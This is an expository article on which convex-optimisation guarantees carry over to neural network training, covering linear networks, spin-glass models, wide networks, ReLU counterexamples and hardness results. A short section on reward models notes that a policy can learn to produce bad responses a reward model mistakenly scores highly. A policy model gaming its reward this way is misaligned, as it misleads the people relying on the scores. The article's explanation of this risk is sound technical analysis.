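# Which guarantees from convex optimisation survive in neural network training

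## What convexity guarantees, and why neural network training is not convex

Convex optimisation studies how to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Its unusually strong theorems cover where the lowest point can lie, how many steps it takes a simple algorithm to get near it, and how to check from the current position how much improvement remains. Training a neural network is also a search for the lowest point of a function, using much the same algorithm. But this function is not bowl-shaped, so the theorems do not apply as they stand. Some of their conclusions still hold for networks under other conditions, and some fail. Which conclusions hold matters whenever someone claims that a trained model is as good as its data allow, or that a second training run would have produced the same model.

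### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, sums the results, adds one more adjustable number and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The units form layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The adjustable numbers are called the weights, written together as $w$. If a network has a million weights, $w$ is a point in a space of a million dimensions.

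The training data are inputs paired with the outputs the network should give. The loss $f(w)$ is the average mismatch between these outputs and the network's outputs at weights $w$, for instance the average squared difference. Training means searching for weights with a low loss.

The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ lists the slope of the loss in each weight and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

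$$w_{k+1} = w_k - h\,\nabla f(w_k).$$

Here $h$ is the step size, or learning rate. Too large a step overshoots the minimum, and too small a step wastes time (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). Because a training set can hold millions of examples, engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch at each step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent.

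The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue is positive if the loss bends upward in that direction, negative if it bends downward, and zero if it has no curvature. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, which can happen in several ways. At a global minimum, the loss is the lowest possible. At a bad local minimum, which many papers call "spurious", no small change to the weights lowers the loss, but a lower loss exists elsewhere. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. In a flat region, the gradient is zero or nearly zero across a whole set of weights.

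### Convex functions

A function is convex if its value at any point between two others is never above the straight line joining their values. For all weights $w$ and $v$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f\big((1-t)w + tv\big) \le (1-t)f(w) + t f(v).$$

A differentiable function is convex exactly when its graph lies on or above each of its tangents. If it also has a Hessian, it is convex if and only if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues anywhere. Several standard machine learning methods minimise convex functions. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, lists least-squares regression, support vector machines and logistic regression as examples.

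A strongly convex function curves upward by at least a fixed amount $m > 0$ everywhere, so that its graph lies above each tangent by at least a quadratic bowl:

$$f(v) \ge f(w) + \nabla f(w)^{\top}(v-w) + \frac{m}{2}\|v-w\|^2 .$$

If a function is strongly convex with constant $m$, every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least $m$. Garrigos and Gower (2024) show in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that adding the penalty $\frac{m}{2}\|w\|^2$ to any convex function makes it strongly convex with constant $m$. Ridge regression adds this penalty to least squares.

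### The four guarantees

**No bad local minima.** Convexity alone guarantees that every local minimum is a global minimum. Bubeck proves this in two lines. Suppose $w$ is a local minimum and $v$ is any other point. At a point a small fraction $t$ of the way from $w$ to $v$, the loss is at least $f(w)$, because $w$ is a local minimum, and at most $(1-t)f(w) + tf(v)$, by convexity. So $f(w) \le (1-t)f(w) + tf(v)$, which simplifies to $f(w) \le f(v)$. Since $v$ was arbitrary, $w$ is a global minimum. The tangent property gives the slightly stronger result that any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, because the tangent there is horizontal and the whole graph lies on or above it. A convex function therefore has no saddle points either.

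Convexity alone does not guarantee a single solution. If two points both attain the minimum, so does every point on the line segment between them, and Petersen and Zech conclude that a convex function has no minimiser, exactly one, or infinitely many. For example, $\frac12(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, the loss of a model whose two weights must add up to 1, is convex and attains its minimum at every point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The function $e^{w}$ is also convex, but it has no minimiser because it is always positive and approaches zero as $w$ tends to minus infinity.

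A function is strictly convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph lies strictly below the line joining them. Such a function has at most one minimiser, but it may have none. For example, $e^{w}$ is strictly convex but keeps decreasing towards 0 as $w \to -\infty$ without reaching it. A strongly convex function is strictly convex and also stays above a quadratic bowl, so it cannot keep decreasing forever and has exactly one minimiser.

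**Guaranteed speed.** How fast gradient descent is guaranteed to approach the minimum value depends on what is known about the function besides convexity, and the step size must be chosen accordingly. Let $w^*$ be a minimiser.

Suppose we have only a bound $G$ on the size of the gradient, and a minimiser lies somewhere within distance $R$ of the start. The method takes $t$ steps of size $R/(G\sqrt{t})$ and moves any point that leaves the ball of radius $R$ around the start back to its edge. Bubeck proves that the loss at the average of the points visited is then within $RG/\sqrt{t}$ of the minimum. Making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

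A bound on curvature does better. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds $M$ anywhere, a step of size $1/M$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f(w)\|^2/2M$, and from this Davenport and Romberg (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent*, derive, for convex $f$,

$$f(w_k) - f(w^*) \le \frac{M}{2k}\|w_0 - w^*\|^2 .$$

Ten times the accuracy now takes ten times as many steps. If the loss is also strongly convex, each step multiplies the remaining excess loss by at most $1 - m/M$, so this excess shrinks geometrically. When $M$ is a hundred times $m$, cutting it by a factor of a million takes about 1,400 steps. None of these formulas contains the number of weights, which is a large part of their appeal for big models, though Bubeck warns that $R$ and the gradient bound may grow with that number.

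This guarantee depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook. First, choosing a safe step size requires knowing $M$ or an upper bound on it. A step smaller than $1/M$ still converges, only more slowly, but on a quadratic with curvature $M$, a step of size $h$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $|1 - hM|$, so the distance grows once $h$ exceeds $2/M$. Second, the gradient must be exact. Petersen and Zech show that with random batches and a constant step, the weights keep moving around the minimum instead of settling on it. A learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each step over the course of a run, can fix this. If the steps shrink roughly like $1/k$, the expected excess loss of a strongly convex function also falls like $1/k$, which is slower than the geometric rate.

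**A checkable gap.** The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, so the loss itself does not reveal how much improvement remains. Under strong convexity the gradient does. Take the inequality that defines strong convexity and ask how low its right-hand side can go as $v$ varies. It is a quadratic bowl with its bottom at $v = w - \nabla f(w)/m$, where it equals $f(w) - \|\nabla f(w)\|^2/2m$. No value of $f$ lies below that, the minimum included, and so

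$$f(w) - f(w^*) \le \frac{\|\nabla f(w)\|^2}{2m}.$$

The same inequality with the tangent taken at $w^*$, where the gradient is zero, shows that the excess loss is at least $\frac{m}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2$. The lecture slides *Strong Convexity* set the two bounds side by side, and together they give

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla f(w)\|}{m}.$$

If $m = 0.1$ and the gradient has length 0.01, the loss is within 0.0005 of the best possible and the weights are within 0.1 of the solution. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls the gradient norm, used like this, a certificate of near-optimality. The certificate is useful because it holds however $w$ was found.

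How useful the two formulas are depends on $m$. For $f(w) = \frac{m}{2}w^2$ with $m$ equal to one millionth, the gradient at $w = 1000$ is 0.001, small enough to suggest convergence, but the excess loss is one half. When $m$ is zero, the formulas give no bound at all. Plain convexity still gives the weaker bound $f(w) - f(w^*) \le \|\nabla f(w)\|\,\|w - w^*\|$, but this helps only if the distance to the solution is roughly known. A ridge penalty is convenient here because choosing its strength gives a valid $m$ from the start.

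The bound on excess loss is called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. It requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a positive constant times the excess loss. Garrigos and Gower point out that it can hold without convexity, as it does for $t^2 + 3\sin^2 t$, and that together with a curvature bound it guarantees the geometric rate. The speed guarantee and the check on the loss therefore do not require convexity. The bound on the distance to the solution does not carry over in the same form, because a PL function may have many solutions.

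### A network with two weights

In most networks the mismatch is a convex function of the network's output. The trouble starts one step earlier, in how the output depends on the weights, because each layer multiplies what the previous layer produced. The smallest case has one input, one hidden unit with no activation function and one output, so that the network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. Give it a single training example, input 1 and desired output 1, and take half the squared error:

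$$f(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 .$$

The loss is zero at both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so convexity would require it to be at most zero at their midpoint, $(0,0)$. The loss there is one half, so the function is not convex.

The gradient is $(w_1w_2 - 1)$ times the vector $(w_2, w_1)$, so it vanishes in just two situations: when $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and at the origin. The first set is a hyperbola of global minima with two separate branches. At the origin the Hessian is

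$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$. Along the line $w_1 = -w_2$ the loss rises from the origin, and along $w_1 = w_2$ it falls. The origin is a saddle. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) uses this same network as its introductory example.

Of the four guarantees, the absence of bad local minima holds here even without convexity, because every point of zero gradient is either a global minimum or the saddle.

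The guarantee of a single solution does not survive. The failure is worse than for $\frac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, whose minimisers form one straight line, because here they form a hyperbola. The point a run reaches on the hyperbola depends on where it starts. When the steps are very small, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant along the path, so a run from $(2, 0)$ ends near $(2.06, 0.49)$ and a run from $(0.1, 0)$ ends near $(1, 1)$. The networks at these two end points compute the same function but differ in sharpness. At a minimum of this loss the sharpness equals $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is about 4.5 at the first end point and 2 at the second, and it grows without limit further out along the hyperbola.

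That last fact undermines the guarantee of speed, because no single $M$ bounds the curvature everywhere, so no single step size is safe from every start. Some starts fail with any step size. A run that begins at the origin never moves. A run that begins on the line $w_2 = -w_1$ stays on it, and with small steps it ends at the saddle, where the loss is one half. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) derives this invariance for losses of this product form. A random start, however, misses all of these points.

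The guarantee that fails most clearly is the checkable gap, the bound on excess loss computed from the gradient's length. At $(0.01, 0.01)$ the gradient has length 0.014, but the excess loss is almost 0.5. If the function were strongly convex with $m = 0.1$, a gradient of that length would imply an excess loss of at most 0.001.

Without convexity, gradient descent can still reach a point where the gradient is small. As long as the curvature stays below $M$ along the path, each step of size $1/M$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/2M$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so at least one of the first $k$ steps starts from a point where the squared gradient norm is no more than $2M f(w_0)/k$. Kakade states a result of this form in *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more*, and adds that it is generally hard to tell whether such a point is a saddle, a local minimum or a global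 minimum.

### Swapping hidden units

A network with two weights and no activation function is very artificial, but the midpoint argument applies far more widely. Swapping two units in any hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the point $w$ without changing what the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same loss.

A network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of $x$ if one unit has incoming weight 1, the other has incoming weight $-1$, and the network adds their outputs. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to $-1$ and 1 but leaves the network's output unchanged. At the midpoint between these two settings, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. On the training inputs 1 and $-1$, half the average squared error is zero at both settings and one half at the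 midpoint.

The argument extends to any network with one hidden layer in which some weights fit the data better than a single hidden unit could. Averaging those weights over all orderings of the hidden units makes the units identical, so the network can do no more than one unit with a larger outgoing weight. If the loss were convex, the averaged weights would have a loss no higher than that of the original weights, which contradicts the assumption that one unit cannot fit the data as well. The loss can therefore be convex only if the extra hidden units do not improve the fit.

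Theorems about networks have to account for this. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), which studies two units (the students) trained to imitate two fixed ones, classifies the points of zero gradient only "after possibly swapping the students". ReLU units also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The same rescaling produces the hyperbola in the two-weight example.

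These symmetries are fairly harmless in themselves. Reordered copies of a network give the same output for every input, and if one is a bad local minimum, they all are. But the symmetries mean that almost no network has a unique solution in the space of weights. One can still ask whether different runs arrive at the same *function*, and the answer has practical consequences.

### Reward models and safety classifiers

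The four guarantees have some importance for AI safety because of two kinds of trained model. One is the reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score a language model's responses. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model's weights so that its scores agree with their choices. Training usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the other's. Developers then use the scores to train another model, the policy, or to select among its outputs. Training teaches the policy to produce responses that score highly, so it can learn to produce bad responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Anyone relying on the scores would want to know whether training found the best fit to the comparisons, and whether another run on the same comparisons would have ranked new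 responses the same way.

A safety classifier labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless so that a system can act on the label, for instance by refusing to answer. Some safety classifiers are whole neural networks, so training them is non-convex for the reasons described above. Others are linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. Fitting a probe by logistic regression is a convex problem. However, if the data are perfectly separable and there is no penalty on the weights, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, much like $e^{w}$.

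For both kinds of model, all four guarantees concern the loss on the training data. Petersen and Zech distinguish this loss from the risk, which is the average loss on new examples from the same source. A network that has memorised its training examples can have a very low training loss and a high risk. New examples may also come from a different source, so a classifier proven to be at the global minimum of its training loss can still let through a harmful prompt written in a style absent from its training data.

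## Proofs and counterexamples on whether every local minimum is global

The two-weight network has no bad local minima even though its loss is not convex. A 1989 theorem and its extensions show that networks of any size have this property if they have no activation functions. Adding activation functions usually removes it, although very wide networks keep a weaker version.

### Linear networks

A linear network has layers but no activation function. With $H$ hidden layers, it multiplies an input $x$ by $H+1$ weight matrices and outputs $W_{H+1}W_H\cdots W_1x$. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so one layer can compute anything a deep linear network can, and least squares finds the best single layer directly. Theorists study these networks because the multiplication of layers is the only thing that makes their loss non-convex.

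Baldi and Hornik proved the first theorem in 1989, for squared error and one hidden layer. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) restates their result that every local minimum is global when the network has as many outputs as inputs and a narrower hidden layer between them. Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the same holds for deeper networks, and Kawaguchi proved it in 2016.

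Write the training inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the desired outputs as the columns of $Y$. Kawaguchi's theorem assumes that $XX^\top$ and $XY^\top$ have full rank, that the network has no more outputs than inputs, and that the matrix

$$\Sigma = YX^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} XY^\top$$

has distinct eigenvalues. $\Sigma$ describes how the predictions of ordinary least squares spread out over the output dimensions. Kawaguchi considers these assumptions realistic and easy to satisfy, though the first does require at least as many examples as inputs. For squared error, any depth and any layer widths, it then follows that every local minimum is global and that every other point of zero gradient is a saddle.

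The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one unit per layer and one training example, where the loss is $\frac12(w_1w_2\cdots w_D-1)^2$. Suppose there were a local minimum at which the product of the weights is not 1. If no weight is zero, a small change to any one of them can move the product closer to 1 and lower the loss, which is a contradiction. If exactly one weight is zero, the same is true of changing that weight. If several weights are zero, moving all but one of them slightly away from zero leaves the product at zero and the loss unchanged. If the move is small enough, the new point is also a local minimum, because it has the same loss and all points close to it lie in the region around the first point where the loss is no lower. But now only one weight is zero, and changing it lowers the loss, which is again a contradiction.

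For matrices, *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a simpler proof than Kawaguchi's. It shows that every local minimum of the deep network corresponds to a local minimum of a shallow model, in which a single matrix replaces the product of the weight matrices. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, this matrix can take any value, and the squared error is convex in it. A narrower hidden layer limits the matrix's rank, and matrices of limited rank do not form a convex set, but squared error still has no bad local minimum. The best matrix uses the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues. If a solution uses other eigenvectors, turning one of them slightly towards an omitted eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue lowers the loss.

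*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves that every local minimum of a deep linear network is global for any convex, differentiable loss, not only squared error, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. The loss must be differentiable because, with some convex losses that have a kink, deep linear networks have local minima that are not global.

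### How depth worsens saddle points

Depth does, however, make the saddles worse. Add a third weight to the two-weight network:

$$f(w_1,w_2,w_3)=\tfrac12(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2 .$$

The origin is still a saddle, since the loss falls when all three weights grow together. With two weights, the Hessian at the origin has an eigenvalue of $-1$, whose eigenvector is a descent direction. With three, the Hessian there is the zero matrix, so it can't be used to find one.

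When all weights equal $t$, the loss is $\frac12-t^2+\frac12t^4$ with two weights and $\frac12-t^3+\frac12t^6$ with three. Moving from $t=0$ to $t=0.01$ lowers the loss by about one ten-thousandth with two weights and one millionth with three. A training run that starts near the origin therefore begins with a much smaller gradient in the deeper network.

Kawaguchi proves that, for linear networks generally, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle when there is one hidden layer, but not at every saddle when there are two or more. At the saddles without one, the gradient is zero and the loss curves downward in no direction, as at a local minimum. The gradient and Hessian therefore cannot always distinguish saddles from minima in deep linear networks, so Kawaguchi's proof had to go beyond them.

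### The spin-glass argument

Linear networks lack the nonlinearities that make networks useful, so these theorems could not explain why engineers were so successful with ReLU networks. Several researchers had noticed that repeated training runs of a large network ended with very similar performance. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) offered an explanation from statistical physics in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*.

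Call a ReLU unit on for a given input if its total is positive, and off otherwise. Call a route from one input through one unit in every hidden layer to the output a path. If the network has no additive terms, its output is a sum over paths. Each path whose units are all on contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along the way. This much is exact. To get further, the paper makes several assumptions:

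- Each path has its own input, drawn independently from a normal distribution. In a real network, one pixel feeds a great many paths.
- Every path is on with the same probability, independently of the input.
- Most weights are redundant, so that a network with far fewer distinct weights makes nearly the same predictions.
- The distinct weights are spread almost evenly over the network's connections.
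- The sum of the squared weights is fixed, so the weights lie on a sphere.

With $D$ layers of weights, the loss then becomes, up to constants,

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(D-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_D=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1\dots i_D}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_D},$$

where the $X$ are independent normal random numbers and $\Lambda$ grows with the size of the network. Physicists know this function as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had worked out in 2010 where its points of zero gradient lie. When $\Lambda$ is large, those above the level $-2\Lambda\sqrt{(D-1)/D}$ are, with overwhelming probability, saddles with many descending directions. The local minima lie in a band between that level and the global minimum.

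For $D=3$, the paper's formulas place the band between about $-1.657\Lambda$ and $-1.633\Lambda$, so every local minimum in it is within 1.5 per cent of the lowest value. The number of local minima grows exponentially with $\Lambda$, but hardly any of them are bad. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends in this band. Reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long, and they thought it pointless anyway because the global minimum often overfits.

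The argument persuaded many people because it explained what they already saw in practice and came with experiments. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units on small images of handwritten digits. After rescaling, the spread of the test losses narrowed as the networks grew. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 units to 0.41 with 500, which suggested that lowering the training loss further brought less and less benefit. In *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), E, Ma and colleagues count the Choromanska paper among the earliest to suggest that large networks might have simpler loss landscapes than small ones.

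The runs in these experiments gave similar results, but nobody knew the lowest possible loss, so the experiments do not show whether the runs came close to it.

More seriously, Kawaguchi points out that the desired outputs drop out of the theory's final formula, so the loss is the same whatever the labels are. The activation function drops out too. Choromanska and colleagues called some of their own assumptions possibly unrealistic, and in 2015 they posed removing them as an open problem. Kawaguchi dropped most of the assumptions and still derived the stronger conclusion that every local minimum is global. But he kept the assumption that paths switch on at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over these random switches turns a ReLU network into a linear one, to which his theorem applies. In a real ReLU network, however, the inputs and the weights determine which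 units are on.

Later work extended the spin-glass analogy without fixing this problem. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) applied it to networks with skip connections. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU but still described the assumptions behind the original link as "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer derives explicit links to networks and instead uses spin-glass functions to study gradient descent in many dimensions.

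Petersen and Zech give a simpler reason to expect high-loss points of zero gradient to be saddles. Let $\Phi_i$ be the network's output on example $i$ and $e_i$ its error there. For the average squared error over $n$ examples, the Hessian is

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\Phi_i\nabla\Phi_i^\top+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\nabla^2\Phi_i .$$

The first sum never has a negative eigenvalue, so downward curvature can come only from the second sum, which grows with the errors. A point with large errors is therefore more likely to have a direction in which the loss decreases than a point with small ones. This is only a heuristic. Petersen and Zech note that making it precise takes quite strong assumptions, and that it is hard to tell whether a given problem satisfies them.

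### Wide networks and valleys

A theorem that doesn't assume random switches has been proved for wide networks, but it concerns valleys instead of local minima. The set of weights at which the loss is at most some level $c$ may consist of separate pieces, with no path between them along which the loss stays at or below $c$. A piece that contains no global minimum is a bad valley, called a "spurious valley" in the literature since at least *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018). If a loss has no bad valleys, then from any starting point there is a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never exceeds its starting value.

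Petersen and Zech prove that there are no bad valleys when the network has one hidden layer, one output and at least as many hidden units as training examples. They also assume that the loss is convex in the network's output, that a global minimum exists, and that the activation function is not a polynomial and satisfies a mild regularity condition, which ReLU meets.

Each hidden unit's outputs on the $n$ training examples form a vector of length $n$. If these vectors span all $n$ dimensions, then for any desired outputs on the training data, including those of a global minimum, some choice of output weights produces them. The proof constructs the path by keeping the hidden layer fixed and moving the output weights in a straight line to weights that produce the global minimum's outputs. The loss is convex along this line, so it falls until it reaches its global minimum value.

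If the vectors do not span all $n$ dimensions, at least one unit is redundant because its vector is a combination of the others. One can gradually reduce its outgoing weight to zero while adjusting the other units' outgoing weights to keep the network's outputs on the training data the same. The redundant unit then has no effect on the output, so one can freely change its incoming weights until its vector points in a new direction. Such a direction always exists because the activation function is not a polynomial. Repeating this eventually gives vectors that span all $n$ dimensions, without raising the loss at any point.

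The path crosses regions where the loss is flat, and gradient descent does not move there. "No bad valley" is therefore a weaker guarantee than "no bad local minimum". Petersen and Zech introduce the result as one about local minima, although their proof covers only valleys.

*Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* (Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann, 2020) gives an example of a bad local minimum that does not lie in a bad valley. In its smallest version, one hidden unit squares its input, so the network outputs $\lambda(qx)^2$ with weights $q$ and $\lambda$. For the single example $x=1$, $y=1$, the squared error is $(1-\lambda q^2)^2$. At $q=0$ and $\lambda=-1$, the output is zero and the loss is 1. Small changes leave $\lambda$ negative, so the output stays at or below zero and the loss cannot fall. The point is therefore a bad local minimum. It is not in a bad valley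 because, with $q$ held at zero, $\lambda$ can rise to $+1$ without changing the loss, and $q$ can then grow to 1, where the loss is zero.

Gradient descent does not follow this route. With very small steps, $\lambda^2-q^2/2$ stays constant during training, so a run from $\lambda=-1$, $q=0.1$ ends at about $\lambda=-0.9975$, $q=0$, with a loss of 1. The same happens from every start with $\lambda<0$ and $\lambda^2>q^2/2$. If the starting direction from the origin is uniformly random, this happens in about 30 per cent of runs.

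### Counterexamples with ReLU and similar activations

An even smaller example uses one ReLU unit with one weight, again trained on $x=1$, $y=1$:

$$f(w)=\tfrac12\big(\max(0,w)-1\big)^2 .$$

The unit outputs zero at every negative weight, so the loss there is one half and the gradient is zero. Every negative weight is therefore a local minimum that is not global. If the starting weight is as likely to be negative as positive, training never changes the weight in half of all runs.

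An adjustable output bias would fix this case, because it could fit a single example by itself, but it doesn't help with two. Let the inputs 1 and 2 have desired outputs 0 and 1, which the unit $\max(0,x-1)$ fits exactly. If the unit instead has an incoming weight of $-1$ and a bias of 0, it is off for both examples. The network then does best by outputting $1/2$ for both. Half the average squared error is $1/8$, and no small change to any weight or bias reduces it. The Hessian heuristic fails here because a unit that is off contributes no curvature, however large the errors.

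Bad local minima can occur even without the flat half of ReLU. Leaky ReLU has no flat half because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero. In 2018, Yun and colleagues proved that networks with activations of this type have bad local minima whenever no straight-line function fits the data exactly. Their theorem covers squared error, one output and one hidden layer of at least two units.

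The reason is that such a network can behave exactly like a linear one. Suppose the inputs $-1$, 0 and 1 have desired outputs 1, 0 and 1. Two leaky ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and $-1$ can fit these data exactly, given suitable outgoing weights. If both units instead have incoming weight 1 and a bias of 2, they receive only positive totals on the training data, so both behave linearly, and they still do after any small change to the weights. Near this point, the network can therefore fit only straight lines to the data. The best one is the constant two thirds, where half the average squared error is one ninth. If the outgoing weights make the network output that constant, no small change can lower the loss. This holds even when the activation function bends only slightly. If it multiplies negative numbers by 0.99, the first pair of units still fits the data exactly with outgoing weights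 of 100, and the bad minimum remains.

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, show that networks of any depth with a single output have a continuum of bad local minima, all with the loss of the best affine fit, if certain conditions hold. Each hidden layer must have at least two units, no affine function may fit the data exactly, and the loss must satisfy mild conditions that squared error meets. The activations may be any continuous, non-polynomial functions that are affine with nonzero slope on some interval. If the activation in at least one layer is constant on some interval, as ReLU is, one unit per layer is enough and the data need only have desired outputs that are not all equal. The bad minima then have the loss of the best constant prediction.

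These local minima are easy to construct, as in the examples above, but it is harder to prove that better weights always exist. To do this, Christof and Kowalczyk use the universal approximation theorem, which states that sufficiently wide networks can approximate any continuous function. Roughly, in the sloping case, one unit in each layer reproduces the straight-line fit, and a second unit in each layer adds a small correction. If no correction lowered the loss, the derivative of the loss would be zero for every function that such corrections can build up, and so, by the theorem, for every continuous function. This can happen only if the straight line already fits the data.

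Because networks can approximate functions that a straight line cannot fit, a better solution than the straight line is guaranteed to exist. For squared error on finite data, Christof and Kowalczyk report that the loss at the straight-line minima can be arbitrarily far above the optimum, and that a penalty on the weights does not generally remove these minima.

Extra width does not remove bad local minima either. A network with three leaky ReLU units has as many hidden units as there are examples above, so its loss has no bad valley when it is trained on them. Predicting the constant two thirds is still a bad local minimum. Escaping it would require moving a redundant unit, without changing the loss, until its bend lay among the data.

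### How often training ends in a bad minimum

A counterexample shows that bad minima exist, but training might almost never reach them. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) measured how often training reaches them. They trained a "student" network of ReLU units to match the output of a fixed "teacher" network of the same kind. Each network's output was the sum of its units' outputs. The inputs followed a normal distribution, and the teacher's weight vectors were perpendicular to one another and had length 1. The loss was the exact average over all possible inputs, so a lack of data could not explain a poor result. A student with at least as many units as the teacher can reach a loss of zero by copying it.

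Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes up to 20 units. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a bad local minimum.

| Teacher units | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
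| 20 | 94% | not tested |

With two or more extra units, no run ended at a bad minimum at any size tested. With fewer than six teacher units, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. One extra unit helps a great deal for small teachers, but with a 19-unit teacher about half the runs still end at a bad minimum. These results therefore don't show that two extra units would be enough for a teacher with hundreds.

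Computers round numbers, so a gradient that looks like zero might not be zero. Safran and Shamir dealt with this by a computer-assisted proof. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was tiny, then bounded three quantities with guaranteed precision. Let $\epsilon$ be a bound on the length of the gradient, $\mu$ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and $B$ a bound on the third derivatives nearby. At distance $t$ from the final point $w$, the loss is at least

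$$f(w)-\epsilon t+\tfrac12\mu t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3 .$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough compared with $\mu^2/B$, this exceeds $f(w)$ everywhere on some small sphere around $w$. The lowest point inside the sphere must then be a local minimum, but not a global one, because the loss there is well above zero. For six units, this minimum lies within about one ten-millionth of the computed point and has a loss of about 0.025.

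In that minimum, five student units each nearly match one teacher unit but also point slightly towards the sixth. The remaining student unit points away from the sixth teacher unit. Correcting this would require reversing its direction, and every small move that way raises the loss.

The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at these bad local minima is positive, so the loss rises in every direction. The minima are therefore isolated points, unlike the flat minima of a very wide network. This is consistent with the theorem on wide networks, because the loss here averages over infinitely many inputs and no network has that many hidden units.

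The trapped runs still reached a low loss, averaging about 0.025 with six units and 0.033 with 20. A student that output the best constant would have had a loss of about 1.02 and 3.41 respectively, so the trapped runs removed roughly 98 and 99 per cent of that loss. In this set-up, the claim that every local minimum is global is false, but the results are much more consistent with the looser claim that local minima are usually good.

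### Worst-case hardness

Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that training a very small network is NP-hard. Their network has two hidden units and one output unit, and each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The task is to decide whether any weights classify all the training examples correctly. If an algorithm could always do this in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, similarly fast algorithms would exist for a large class of other problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and most computer scientists believe that none do. Kawaguchi writes that worries about such hardness once drove many researchers away from neural networks and towards methods that need only convex optimisation.

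The theorem concerns worst-case data sets, so it does not show that photographs or sentences are hard to learn from. A method can fail on a few contrived data sets and still succeed on nearly all the data people actually have. Safran and Shamir add that some hardness results hold even when the inputs follow a particular distribution. Those results do not apply under strong assumptions about both the inputs and the network that generated the labels.

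The hardness also depends on fixing the network's size. With as many hidden units as examples, one can usually fit the data exactly by choosing the hidden weights at random and solving linear equations for the output weights. A small network that fits the same data may still be very hard to find. Hardness alone doesn't imply bad local minima, since flat regions or saddles can also slow a search. Unless P = NP, Blum and Rivest's result rules out a fast method guaranteed to find the best weights of a small network for every data set.

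### The exact conditions

| Network and loss | Conditions | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, any depth, squared error | Full-rank data matrices, no more outputs than inputs, distinct eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ | Every local minimum is global (Kawaguchi) |
| Linear, any depth, convex differentiable loss | No hidden layer narrower than both input and output | Every local minimum is global (*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*) |
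| One hidden layer and one output, non-polynomial activation, convex loss | At least as many hidden units as examples, and a global minimum exists | No bad valley, but flat bad local minima can remain (Petersen and Zech) |
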